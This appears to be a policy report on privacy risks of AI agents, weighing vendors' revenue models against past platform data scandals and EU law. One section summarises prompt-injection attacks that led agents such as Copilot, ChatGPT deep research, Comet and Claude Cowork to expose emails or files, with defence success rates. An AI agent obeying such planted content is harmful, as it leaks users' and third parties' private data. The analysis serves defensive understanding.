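Vendors offer businesses stronger promises than they offer consumers. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, which is governed by their contracts instead. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lets these customers control their own encryption keys and, if they qualify, choose how long OpenAI keeps their data. OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* makes a softer promise, to remove personal identifiers from training data "wherever possible".

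The table sets out the main terms as the vendors have announced them.

| Product | Training on users' content | Use for advertising |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | On unless the user switches it off | Ads on the free and Go plans |
| ChatGPT, business and education plans | Off by default | None |
| Claude, consumer plans | The user chooses, with the switch preset to on | None |
| Claude, business plans | Off by default | None |
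| Meta AI | Yes | Yes, with some topics and regions left out |
| Muse | On unless the user opts out | Meta promises none |

Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025. OpenAI did not train on data from connected accounts if the user belonged to a business, a team or an educational institution. For everyone else, including individuals with paid subscriptions, it switched training on by default. Schools and companies can read a contract and take their staff or students elsewhere, and many have their own confidentiality duties. Privacy International argues that training should be opt-in for all users.

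OpenAI can evidently run the same service without training on what users share. The different defaults suggest that it restricts its use of data when a buyer insists, and that individual consumers are rarely able to insist.

### Microsoft rebuilds Recall

Public criticism can have a similar effect. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots and lets users search what they have seen on their computers. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new range of PCs. Security researchers who tried early versions found that other software running under the same user account could read the text Recall stored, which could include private messages and financial details.

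Microsoft responded quickly, making Recall opt-in on 7 June 2024 and requiring users to confirm their identity with a face, fingerprint or PIN before searching it. A week later it withdrew Recall from the launch planned for 18 June. In September it described a new design that kept the data encrypted in a protected part of the computer, filtered out details such as passwords and card numbers, and let users uninstall Recall. It did not release Recall widely until April 2025, about ten months late.

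Microsoft's Recall is a poor example of a vendor neglecting protection because it profits from data. The screenshots stayed on the user's computer, and Microsoft said it would not use them to train models. The company stood to gain from selling new PCs. Microsoft produced a safer design in about four months, which suggests that the original weakness came from haste or misjudgement.

The changes gave less protection to people who had never chosen Recall, because a Recall user's screenshots could still include messages that other people had sent. In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, and complained that Microsoft had given developers no better way to keep their apps out of Recall.

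### Apple limits agents' access to the Mac

Apple's controls concern what other companies' agents can read. iPhone users cannot give an outside app permission to read their email or iMessages. The Mac's Full Disk Access permission, which Apple created mainly for backup software, lets an app read almost everything on the computer. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) argues that many Mac users wrongly expect the same protection they have on their phones, and so approve every request from an app such as Muse.

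In September 2026 Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., accused Muse of reading private messages on his Mac without permission. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) reports that Aten said he had not turned on Full Disk Access. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both that permission and a separate connection to Apple's Messages app. Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026) adds that Aten said he had declined the connection and later found it switched on. Heer found Aten's account confusing because it did not clearly describe the circumstances, and the dispute remains unresolved.

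On 2 October Apple announced that it would add controls so that users could grant such access "only with very explicit user action". Without naming any company, it warned that agents increased the risks and that access to messages also compromised the privacy of the people users correspond with, which is one of the externalities behind the critics' argument.

Apple released a test version of the new controls on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, by the Mac developer Michael Tsai (2026), describes how they work. The default button now lets the user choose particular folders. A user who prefers full access must click a red button for each type of data at risk and then enter a password. The settings then display a permanent warning. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that users can also limit which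 apps a tool may control, for example by letting it into Mail but not Messages.

This brings the Mac closer to least privilege, but the first version had gaps. Existing permissions stayed in force, so an agent with full access kept it. Michael Tsai also objected that an app could not ask for the folders it needed or find out which ones it had received. It had to send the user to the settings page with instructions, which took more steps than before. The third beta, in early December, addressed Tsai's first objection. Apps can now request particular private folders, according to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026). The new prompts also show how many emails or messages an app could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*). A user may understand the request better from a number in the thousands than from the name of a permission.

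Apple had its own reasons to impose the controls. Gruber suggests that Mac users blame Apple when Muse reads their messages, so Apple bears part of the harm from Meta's product through complaints and lost trust, yet earns nothing from what Muse learns. The controls also make rivals' agents harder to set up while Apple develops its own assistant. Apple may have had both motives, but neither would have led Meta to impose the same limits on itself. The controls also have a drawback, since Heer and Gruber both rely on non-AI tools with full access and worry that Apple will restrict those too.

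### Prompt injection and the release of agents

Vendors have been fairly open about prompt injection. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged "new risks" because the agent could work directly with data from connected accounts and websites where the user had logged in. It ran the agent on a separate virtual machine and required the user's approval before consequential actions. It also said it did not collect what users typed, such as passwords, while controlling the agent's browser. But Privacy International points out that OpenAI left users to weigh the risks when deciding what to share.

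In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem at the time. In December the company said the problem was unlikely ever to go away completely, and compared it to online scams.

Anthropic published results from testing a browser agent on 123 cases of attempted prompt injection before releasing it in August 2025. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic at first limited the release to 1,000 subscribers. In November it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for a newer model in a different test, and wrote that even this left a meaningful risk. An agent may read thousands of pages in a year, and an attacker can try many times.

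Outside researchers continued to find weaknesses in products on sale. The table gives four examples.

| Product | What an attack could have exposed | Reported to the vendor | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Internal business documents and messages | January 2025 | Fixed it in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT's deep research agent | A connected Gmail inbox | June 2025 | Fixed it by early August 2025 |
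| Perplexity's Comet browser | Data from the user's logged-in accounts | July 2025 | Tried a fix within two days, which testers found incomplete |
| Claude Cowork | Files the user had shared with it | October 2025, in an earlier Claude product | Released Cowork in January 2026 with the weakness still present |

The researchers demonstrated these attacks themselves, and Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. Brave, which reported the weakness in Comet, makes a competing browser. The Claude Cowork case is the most troubling because Anthropic already knew of the weakness. A researcher had reported it in October, and Anthropic first rejected the report as outside the scope of its security programme, then accepted it. Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026 with a warning about prompt injection and advice on which files to share. Two days later the security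 firm PromptArmor showed that the weakness affected Cowork, and Anthropic said it would update the product.

Two of these products, Copilot and Cowork, served paying customers and carried no advertising, so dependence on advertising can't explain their weaknesses. Competition to release agents is a more likely explanation, and it affects vendors with every revenue model. Investors can also reward a fast launch. ABC News reported that Meta's shares rose nearly 25% in the weeks after it released Muse, although Amazon had blocked the agent and a Mac security specialist, Patrick Wardle, had advised people not to install it. Wardle argued that attackers could exploit the wide access Muse needs.

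### What a stricter design costs

Vendors can still limit the damage when an attack succeeds. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system designed on the assumption that an attacker may already control the model. GAAP uses ordinary software to check every transfer of private data, instead of relying on another AI model to spot attacks.

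Suppose a user asks an agent to check in for a flight. GAAP stores and labels the user's personal data, such as their date of birth and passport number, in its own database. Before the agent can send an item to the airline, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that item to go to that recipient. If no rule exists, it asks the user and saves the answer. GAAP also records what the airline has received, so if the agent later emails the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP assumes the confirmation may contain the passport number and checks again. Such a rule would probably have treated each new Marketplace buyer as a new recipient, unlike the "Allow Always" setting that released Robb's address.

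GAAP blocked every data-disclosure attack that Stanley and colleagues tried, including some that defeated other advanced systems, but it reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by up to 10%. It does not stop a compromised agent from taking harmful actions other than disclosing data, such as deleting a file. It needs descriptions of where each tool sends data, which Stanley and colleagues hope volunteers will write and check. It suits agents that use well-defined tools better than agents that run improvised programs. It also relies on users to answer its questions sensibly, but users in the permission study by Wu, Yang and colleagues often approved sharing that a task did not need.

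Vendors may find even a small loss of usefulness hard to accept, because users notice a failed booking but few can tell when a system has prevented a leak. A vendor that adopted GAAP would therefore look worse than its rivals in most comparisons, whatever its source of revenue. Anderson and Moore described a similar difficulty for secure software. This difficulty makes a technical remedy less likely to spread through competition alone.

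### Platforms that block rivals' agents

Large platforms also use security as a reason to keep other companies' agents out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of entering customers' accounts after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

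In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found that Comet probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the order. By September Amazon was also blocking Muse, and ABC News described a notice to Muse users that "unauthorized AI" broke Amazon's conditions of use.

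The weakness in Comet gave Amazon a real security argument. But Amazon also earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, much of it from sponsored products in search results that an agent could skip. It was also less strict about its own agent, "Buy for Me", which it began testing in April 2025. The agent buys goods from other shops' websites for people using Amazon's app. Some small retailers later complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon answered that they could opt out.

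Other platforms give their own agents data that rivals would struggle to get. Stanley and colleagues point to Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects its Gemini assistant to a user's Gmail, Drive and search history. According to Gruber, Apple gives outside iPhone apps no permission that would let them read a user's messages, and the European Union wants to change this through its competition rules. A platform can therefore restrict access in one market and benefit from wide access in another.

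The certification that Zhang and Xu propose would help to separate the two motives. A platform could no longer cite security as its reason for refusing an agent that had met independent standards for authorisation and data handling.

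## What past data scandals at platforms showed

Outsiders can rarely tell why a platform opens or closes access to its users' data. Facebook (now Meta) is an exception, because lawsuits and a parliamentary inquiry made hundreds of pages of its internal records public. Its developer platform is the closest precedent for AI agents, since it let outside software read many people's data once a single user had agreed.

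### How apps read the data of users' friends

From April 2010, a Facebook app could ask the person installing it for permission to read their friends' data as well as their own, and the friends received no request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists 30 kinds of data that apps could collect about friends, including birthdays, photos, check-ins, relationships and work histories. Facebook settled the case, so the allegations never went to trial.

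By default, Facebook shared almost everything an app requested about a user's friends, except their religious and political views and the gender they were interested in. Friends who objected had to find a setting called "Apps others use", on a page meant for managing their own apps. People who used no apps had little reason to look there, and very few users changed the setting.

In 2011, the FTC alleged that Facebook had misled people who limited their posts to friends, because the friends' apps could still read them. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required a privacy programme, which an independent assessor would check every two years. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that friends could pass on information to apps. About four months after the order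 took effect, Facebook removed the warning but kept sharing the data with apps. Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, later told the UK Parliament that the company had believed its settings amounted to consent.

Facebook did little to check who received its users' data. More than 36 million apps used the platform in 2012, and their developers only had to tick a box accepting Facebook's rules. Software checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody checked that the policy met those rules. The rules told apps to request only the data they needed, which is close to least privilege, but Facebook routinely granted broad permissions without checking whether the apps needed them.

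In a September 2013 audit, Facebook's staff found one app that had made more than 450 million data requests in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. One employee was surprised that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". The company had already decided in August 2013 to end apps' access to friends' data, partly because it thought users should not be able to give an app the data of friends who had shown no interest in it. But it did not announce the change until April 2014, and existing apps kept their access until April 2015.

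### Cambridge Analytica

The delay gave Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, time to collect the data behind the best-known privacy scandal of the period. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, approached Kogan in January 2014. It wanted to target election ads at voters by personality, and an earlier academic study had found that personality correlated with the Facebook pages people "liked".

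According to the *Complaint* (2019) filed by the SEC, the US securities regulator, Kogan's company hired a survey firm, which paid about 270,000 Facebook users to install an app and take a personality test. The app also collected names, birth dates, locations and likes from these users and many of their friends. Kogan worked out which likes went with which test results, then predicted the personalities of tens of millions of friends who had not taken the test. He matched the scores to Cambridge Analytica's database of American voters. By the end of May 2015, the consultancy had received data on about 30 million Americans. It had paid £200,000 for the second batch, on top of the survey costs.

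About 300,000 people worldwide used the app, and Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, according to the closing letter from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020). More than 99% of those affected had never installed the app, so this is a very large example of the externality in the critics' argument.

Facebook had an early chance to stop the collection in May 2014, when it refused Kogan's request for wider permissions because the request broke its terms. But it left the app's existing access in place, and Kogan went on collecting data for Cambridge Analytica.

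The table shows what Facebook learned and what it told others, as the SEC described it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | Facebook's political advertising staff ask for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica is copying user data in bulk |
| December 2015 | The Guardian reports Kogan's work; Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirm the transfer of personality scores, and Facebook tells them to delete the data |
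| June 2016 | Kogan certifies that Cambridge Analytica also received names, birth dates and likes |
| March 2017 | Facebook tells reporters that its investigation has found nothing to suggest wrongdoing |
| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica certifies that it has deleted the data |
| 16 March 2018 | Facebook discloses the transfer, shortly before newspapers publish the story |

More than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers, knew about the transfer, yet for over two years the company told investors only that such misuse could happen. The SEC found that Facebook had no procedure for telling the people who wrote its financial reports about misuse, and it did not allege a plan to deceive investors. That is evidence of neglect more than calculation, but the false statement to reporters in 2017 is harder to excuse because the press office already knew of the transfer.

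The regulator's final findings on the use of the data were less dramatic than the public debate. The ICO concluded that the data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because Cambridge Analytica had received data on American voters. The consultancy combined the Facebook data with large amounts of legally bought information and analysed it mostly with free, widely used software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and some of its own staff doubted them. The ICO suspected that campaigns used some of the data in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine which data went into which campaign.

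The ICO found that nobody had kept control of the data. Investigators found copies, apparently from Kogan's company and Cambridge Analytica, in personal Gmail accounts and on several servers. Kogan had also shared some of the data with researchers at two universities and with another company. Cambridge Analytica's staff ran deletion scripts in April 2017 but later disagreed about whether they had worked. Ebrahim Bagheri's warning that users cannot take back what an agent has seen also fits this case.

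### Access as a bargaining tool

The best evidence of why Facebook had opened user data so widely comes from a lawsuit separate from the Cambridge Analytica case. It was brought by Six4Three, the developer of an app that lost access to friends' data in 2015. A California court had sealed the internal Facebook documents in the case, but in November 2018 the UK Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee ordered Six4Three's founder, who was visiting London, to hand them over. The committee published 250 pages on 5 December and more with its final report in February 2019.

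In October 2012 Mark Zuckerberg proposed charging developers for reading data, including friends' data, at perhaps $0.10 per user a year. Developers could pay by buying Facebook ads or by using its payment system. In November he favoured free access instead, provided that apps let their users share content back to Facebook. He wrote that an app that made people share more elsewhere might be "good for the world" but was not good for Facebook unless the content also came back. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second most senior executive, replied in support.

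In an email of 27 October 2012, Zuckerberg wrote that he thought Facebook leaked information to developers, but could recall no case in which data had passed from one developer to another and "caused a real issue for us". He judged the danger of leaks by the harm to Facebook, as critics predict in step 2 of their argument. He also misjudged that harm, because Kogan's transfer of data to Cambridge Analytica later proved very expensive for Facebook.

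By 2013 Facebook staff were linking apps' access to user data to advertising budgets. In August, when the Royal Bank of Canada wanted special access for its app, one employee asked whether an advertising budget was tied to the request and was told that the bank would pay for one of the biggest campaigns of its kind in Canada. In September a manager proposed telling apps that they had to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's mobile advertisements to keep their access to data.

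The committee treated the $250,000 rule as settled policy, but the emails don't fully support this. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged only that Facebook had considered such a rule. It also alleged that, while preparing to cut off apps' access to data about users' friends, Facebook weighed how much each affected app spent on advertising or offered in return. Facebook allegedly punished rule-breaking apps more slowly or more lightly if they were valuable partners, and did not tell the independent assessor. These allegations are more serious than the abandoned rule because they concern what Facebook did.

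Commercial motives also led Facebook to restrict access. In January 2013, on the day Twitter launched its video app Vine, Zuckerberg approved cutting Vine off from Facebook's friend data. Computer Weekly, drawing on leaked documents, reports that Facebook cited privacy to explain changes that shut out some developers while it offered others preferential deals. Amazon's security argument for keeping rivals' agents out of its shop raises the suspicion of a similar commercial motive, but nobody has published comparable emails from Amazon.

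Anderson and Moore's account of platforms fits much of this history. Facebook was lax with developers while it needed them, then tightened control once it was established. A Facebook vice president later acknowledged that the company had emphasised growth for many years and had moved towards enforcing its rules only after March 2018.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) argues that Six4Three selected the emails to help its lawsuit, which sought to force Facebook to share friends' data again. The company denied ever selling data and said it had discussed making developers buy advertising but decided to keep the platform free. It said its rule on sharing content back to Facebook only required apps to offer users the option. It also said it would drop its restriction on apps that copied its main functions, and that other platforms had similar restrictions.

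Some of this defence is convincing. Six4Three had an interest in making Facebook look bad, and a company may reject many bad ideas by email. The 2014 change also shows that Facebook sometimes limited access for reasons other than a scandal. Facebook's own research in 2013 found that users worried about sharing data with apps, and an employee warned that requests for sensitive data harmed trust. This supports the view that data-dependent companies have reasons to protect users, although Facebook took about 20 months to carry out its decision.

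Facebook's explanation of "whitelisting", which let chosen companies keep access after others lost it, was weaker. Facebook said that the extensions were short and covered only friends' names and profile pictures. The Justice Department later alleged that more than two dozen developers had kept wider access, some for years, and that some could see friends' locations, religion or relationship status. A few kept access until June 2018. Facebook said in July 2019 that this access had been its mistake, according to the Daily Herald.

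### The penalties and the market's reaction

In 2019, Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy or data security penalty anywhere. It also agreed to pay the SEC $100 million without admitting or denying the agency's allegations, as Hunton's *Facebook to Settle with SEC for $100 Million* reports. The ICO fined it £500,000, the maximum under the UK law in force at the time of the conduct.

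The new FTC order added checks that the 2012 order lacked. Facebook's board had to set up an independent privacy committee, and Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter, with criminal penalties for a false certification. The company had to do a privacy review of every new or changed product before release, and remove developers who could not justify their need for particular data. The order lasts 20 years, so it should cover new products such as Muse. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. According to the Daily Herald, FTC chairman Joe Simons said the agency had limited powers to enforce privacy rules and might have won less in court.

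Facebook's FTC penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, and less than its fourth-quarter profit of $6.9 billion. When newspapers reported in July 2019 that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2%. The rise does not mean the penalty was harmless, because Facebook had set aside $3 billion for it in April and investors may have feared worse terms.

Investors had reacted much more strongly when the scandal broke. Facebook's share price fell 14% in the week after its disclosure, from $185.09 to $159.39 according to the SEC. The company lost roughly $75 billion of market value, 15 times the later penalty. However, the shares recovered within about two months, and users did not leave in large numbers. Facebook had more than 2.2 billion monthly users in 2018 and more than 2.3 billion in early 2019. In the last quarter of 2018, its revenue was 30%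 higher than a year before and its profit was 61% higher.

Facebook might have grown even faster without the scandal, so these figures don't measure how much business it lost. But any loss was too small to stop the growth of a service that people found hard to replace. The share price fell when the misuse was disclosed, years after it happened. A company that fears such a fall has reason both to protect data better and to keep quiet about failures.

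### Concealment and confusing settings

In March 2018, Google engineers found a flaw in Google+, the company's social network, that let apps read profile details users had shared only with particular people. The flaw had existed since 2015 and could have affected up to 500,000 accounts. Google fixed it but did not tell the public until October, when the Wall Street Journal was about to report it.

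The newspaper described an internal memo in which Google's legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with Cambridge Analytica. Google said that its privacy office had decided against a notice because it found no evidence of misuse and could not identify whom to notify. Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, which it presented as a privacy measure, but the short retention also made the security failure harder to investigate. In 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its silence.

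The Google+ case bears on step 3 of the critics' argument, that users cannot see how a vendor handles their data. The memo helps explain why Google stayed silent about the flaw, but not why the flaw existed, and Google found it while reviewing its own security. A vendor that discovered a way to attack its AI agent would also be tempted to stay silent, and users would be even less able to detect the problem.

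Google's location settings made it hard to understand what data it collected. In August 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept storing some people's movements after they had turned off a setting called Location History. Google also stored locations through a second setting, Web & App Activity, which was on by default. In 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 US states $391.5 million over the practice. It said the case concerned old policies it had already changed.

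Arizona, which sued Google separately and settled for $85 million, obtained internal records in which some employees wrote, after the Associated Press report, that they had not understood the location settings either. This could mean that Google made the settings confusing by accident. But Arizona also alleged that Google had tested a version of Android with location settings that were easier to find, saw more people switch them off, and treated this as a problem. If so, Google knew that clearer controls would lead more people to switch off location settings. An agent with separate settings for memory, connected accounts, training and advertising could confuse users in the same way, and its vendor could also measure how many people use each setting.

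### Security data used for advertising

Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers match those details against their own customer lists to target ads at particular people. More than 140 million users provided this information between 2013 and 2019. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle allegations that the practice broke a 2011 FTC order. It had said in 2019 that the use was inadvertent.

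Facebook targeted ads using phone numbers that people had given it to receive login codes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The government argued that users would have wanted to know this before deciding whether to use the security feature. People who expect a company to exploit such details may refuse extra protection, so careless reuse of data can weaken security even without a breach.

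These cases are good evidence for step 1, that data is worth money to a vendor. Both companies earned nearly all their revenue from advertising, and both found an advertising use for data they had collected for another purpose. Neither case includes public evidence that a manager knew about the harm and chose to proceed. An AI agent might hold passwords, identity documents and payment card details for security or convenience, so any reuse could be more damaging.

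### Recordings kept to improve Alexa

Amazon's case involved training data instead of advertising. In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon indefinitely kept children's Alexa voice recordings unless a parent asked for their deletion, and that it sometimes kept written transcripts even then. Amazon paid $25 million to settle, but disputed the allegations and denied breaking the law.

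Amazon had said that it kept recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government argued that children's recordings were especially useful for that because children speak differently from adults. Amazon's motive is therefore evident without a leaked email, and of these motives it is the closest to that of an AI vendor that trains on users' chats. In 2025, Amazon removed a privacy setting from some Echo speakers, which again increased the voice data reaching its servers.

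### Allegations about WhatsApp's security

Most of these cases concern how much data a company collects, reuses or opens to others. There is less evidence that data-dependent companies spent too little on keeping data safe. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in California. Baig alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a record. WhatsApp encrypts message content, so the lawsuit concerned other data, such as contacts and internet addresses. Baig also alleged that attackers took over more than 100,000 accounts a day, that Meta rejected proposed fixes in favour of growth, and that it retaliated when he complained.

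Meta denied this and said that it had dismissed Baig for poor performance, that Baig had overstated the seniority of the job, and that the claims distorted its team's work. The US Labor Department had also rejected Baig's complaint of retaliation. As a former employee in a dispute with the company, Baig has inside knowledge but also a motive to exaggerate. If true, the allegations would support step 5, that protection is too weak, and would mean that Meta violated the 2019 FTC order's requirement of a thorough data security programme. But they would not show that a subscription business of WhatsApp's size would have done better.

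### A limit on lost revenue

In November 2025 Reuters reported on a different kind of harm, fraud by advertisers. According to internal documents it reviewed, Meta estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta blocked an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million.

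Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% figure came from a budget forecast and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

The documents record the trade-off that economists assume, although they have nothing to do with privacy. If Reuters described the limit correctly, Meta limited what it would give up to prevent harm, and fraud victims bore much of the remaining harm. The $10 million safeguard in the opening section failed the same kind of test. An agent vendor with any revenue model could set a similar limit, for example on how many bookings it would accept losing by adding confirmation steps.

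### Companies with other revenue models

A list of scandals cannot show that data-dependent companies behave worse, because it includes only failures that became public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of 100 advertising companies and a group of 100 subscription companies each have ten serious failures a year in total. If journalists and regulators uncover eight in the first group and two in the second, the advertising companies will appear to fail four times as often, even though the rates are the same. Facebook and Google attract more scrutiny than most companies because they are large. Facebook's emails also became public through an unusual sequence of events with no parallel at Apple, Anthropic or a small agent start-up.

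Failures are also easy to find at companies with other revenue models, which is a partial check on whether dependence on user data causes them. Uber, for example, earned its money from commissions on rides. In late 2016 hackers copied data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 US driver's licence numbers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It told neither the people affected nor the FTC, which was already investigating an earlier breach. A new chief executive disclosed the breach in November 2017, and Uber paid US states $148 million.

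Evidence at the trial of Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, showed that he deliberately concealed a breach and told staff that the story outside the security team should be that no investigation existed. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and hiding a felony. Uber had no sizable advertising business to protect, but it did have a reputation and a pending investigation, which would give any company reason to hide a breach. The same reasons can explain Google's silence over Google+, which was a milder case.

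Apple earns most of its money from devices and has long advertised its respect for privacy. In July 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors who checked the quality of its assistant Siri regularly heard confidential medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had been triggered by accident. Apple had not clearly told users that people might listen. It suspended the programme within days, apologised, stopped keeping recordings by default and let people choose whether to take part. In 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing.

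Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook also had people listening to or transcribing users' audio at the time. The five companies made money in different ways but adopted the same practice because each wanted to improve its speech recognition. Their responses did not clearly follow from how they made money either. Google, an advertising company, also moved to asking for permission, while Amazon first offered users a way to opt out.

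The FTC's July 2019 list of the largest privacy penalties is another small sample. Apart from Facebook, it names the credit agency Equifax, British Airways and Uber. Equifax depends heavily on data because it sells information about people's finances, and in 2017 hackers stole the records of about 147 million people through a known flaw that it had not repaired. Few of them had chosen to be in its files, and they couldn't leave, so Fainmesser and colleagues' finding that data-driven firms protect more would not apply to Equifax. British Airways, however, sells flights, and it lost customers' card details in a 2018 breach. Like the scandals, this list includes only companies that authorities caught.

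The table separates evidence of motive from evidence of conduct.

| Case | Main source of revenue | Public evidence on motive |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's developer platform | Advertising | Strong: emails link access to payment, advertising and rivalry |
| Google+ flaw | Advertising | A memo on the reasons for silence, but nothing on the cause of the flaw |
| Google's location settings | Advertising | Mixed: confused staff, and an alleged wish to keep location data flowing |
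| Twitter's use of phone numbers | Advertising | Conduct only |
| Children's Alexa recordings | Retail, cloud services | Amazon's own explanation that recordings improved the product |
| WhatsApp's security | Advertising, through Meta | One former employee's allegations, which Meta denies |
| Meta's scam advertisements | Advertising | Internal documents on revenue limits, which Meta disputes |
| Uber's concealed breach | Commissions | Strong on the concealment; nothing on why security was weak |
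| Apple's review of Siri recordings | Devices | Apple's own explanation that the review improved Siri |
| Equifax breach | Selling data | Conduct only |

The documents provide the strongest evidence about decisions on data access and reuse, where advertising companies had an obvious reason to gather or trade more data. No published document shows a company spending less on security because it depended on user data. Uber and Equifax have very different businesses, and both left large stores of data poorly guarded. This is better evidence that companies in general under-invest in security than that under-investment varies with the revenue model.

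### How closely agents resemble Facebook's platform

AI agents resemble Facebook's apps most closely in that one person's consent exposes many others, including people who were careful with their own settings. Agents can also reach more sensitive data, since a mailbox can hold private messages and bank details, while Kogan's app collected mainly profile information and likes.

Agent vendors that let outside developers add tools have the same problem Facebook had in checking those developers. OpenAI's rules for GPT Actions forbade some of the data collection that auditors found, as Facebook's rules had forbidden Kogan's sale of user data. The comparison is weaker for a vendor that offers no outside tools or tests each one before allowing it.

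Facebook gave app developers data it already held, to attract them and make its own service more valuable. An agent vendor mostly gets access to data that other companies hold, such as email at Google or purchases at Amazon, so it is often in the position of the app developer, and the companies that hold the data may resist. Apple has added new controls on the Mac, whereas in the Cambridge Analytica case Facebook both controlled the permissions and benefited from keeping them loose. A company such as Google, which runs both the mailbox and the agent, is closer to Facebook's position.

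Harm also happens differently with AI agents. Kogan had to register with Facebook, accept its rules, recruit users and break a promise not to pass on data, and the work took about a year. With prompt injection, a stranger with no relationship to the vendor may need only to send an email. Vetting developers would have prevented many of Facebook's problems, but it does little against such an email.

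On the other hand, victims of an agent's mistakes may find out sooner. Most of the 87 million people in the Facebook case learned about it years later, if at all, and few could point to a specific injury. Matt Robb found out within a day, when a stranger arrived at the door. Quick, visible harm should put more pressure on a vendor than the Cambridge Analytica scandal put on Facebook, although leaks from an inbox could be as hard to notice as Kogan's data collection.

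Agent vendors also have a better chance than Facebook did of tracing what went wrong. Facebook had no organised system for tracking data after apps took it, so it could not work out where most of that data had gone. An agent that runs on the vendor's own computers can record each item it reads and sends. That record would help to investigate a leak, but it would also be another store of private data about the user and everyone who writes to them.

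## What privacy law requires of agent vendors

The logs an agent keeps of its actions may count as personal data, as Berrick (2025) points out in *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A vendor can therefore have legal duties over these logs as well as over the person's mail, calendar and purchases that the agent reads. These duties are stricter in the European Union than in most of the United States, and lawmakers in both places wrote them with narrower products in mind.

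### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, places most duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data. For a consumer agent, the controller will usually be the vendor. A "processor" handles data only on a controller's instructions. The table lists the duties that matter most when an agent reads a mailbox.

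| Duty | What the vendor must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | State a specific purpose in advance, and not reuse the mail for an incompatible one | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million |
| Data minimisation | Process no more mail than the purpose needs | 4% or €20 million |
| Legal basis | Have consent, a contract or another recognised ground for each use | 4% or €20 million |
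| Protection by design and by default | Build these limits into the product and its default settings | 2% or €10 million |
| Security | Protect the mail to a level that fits the risk | 2% or €10 million |

The GDPR caps fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the ceiling is €2 billion for collecting too much data and €1 billion for failing to secure it. The GDPR treats excessive collection as at least as serious as weak security, although regulators can also punish weak security as a breach of the regulation's basic principles, which carries the higher ceiling.

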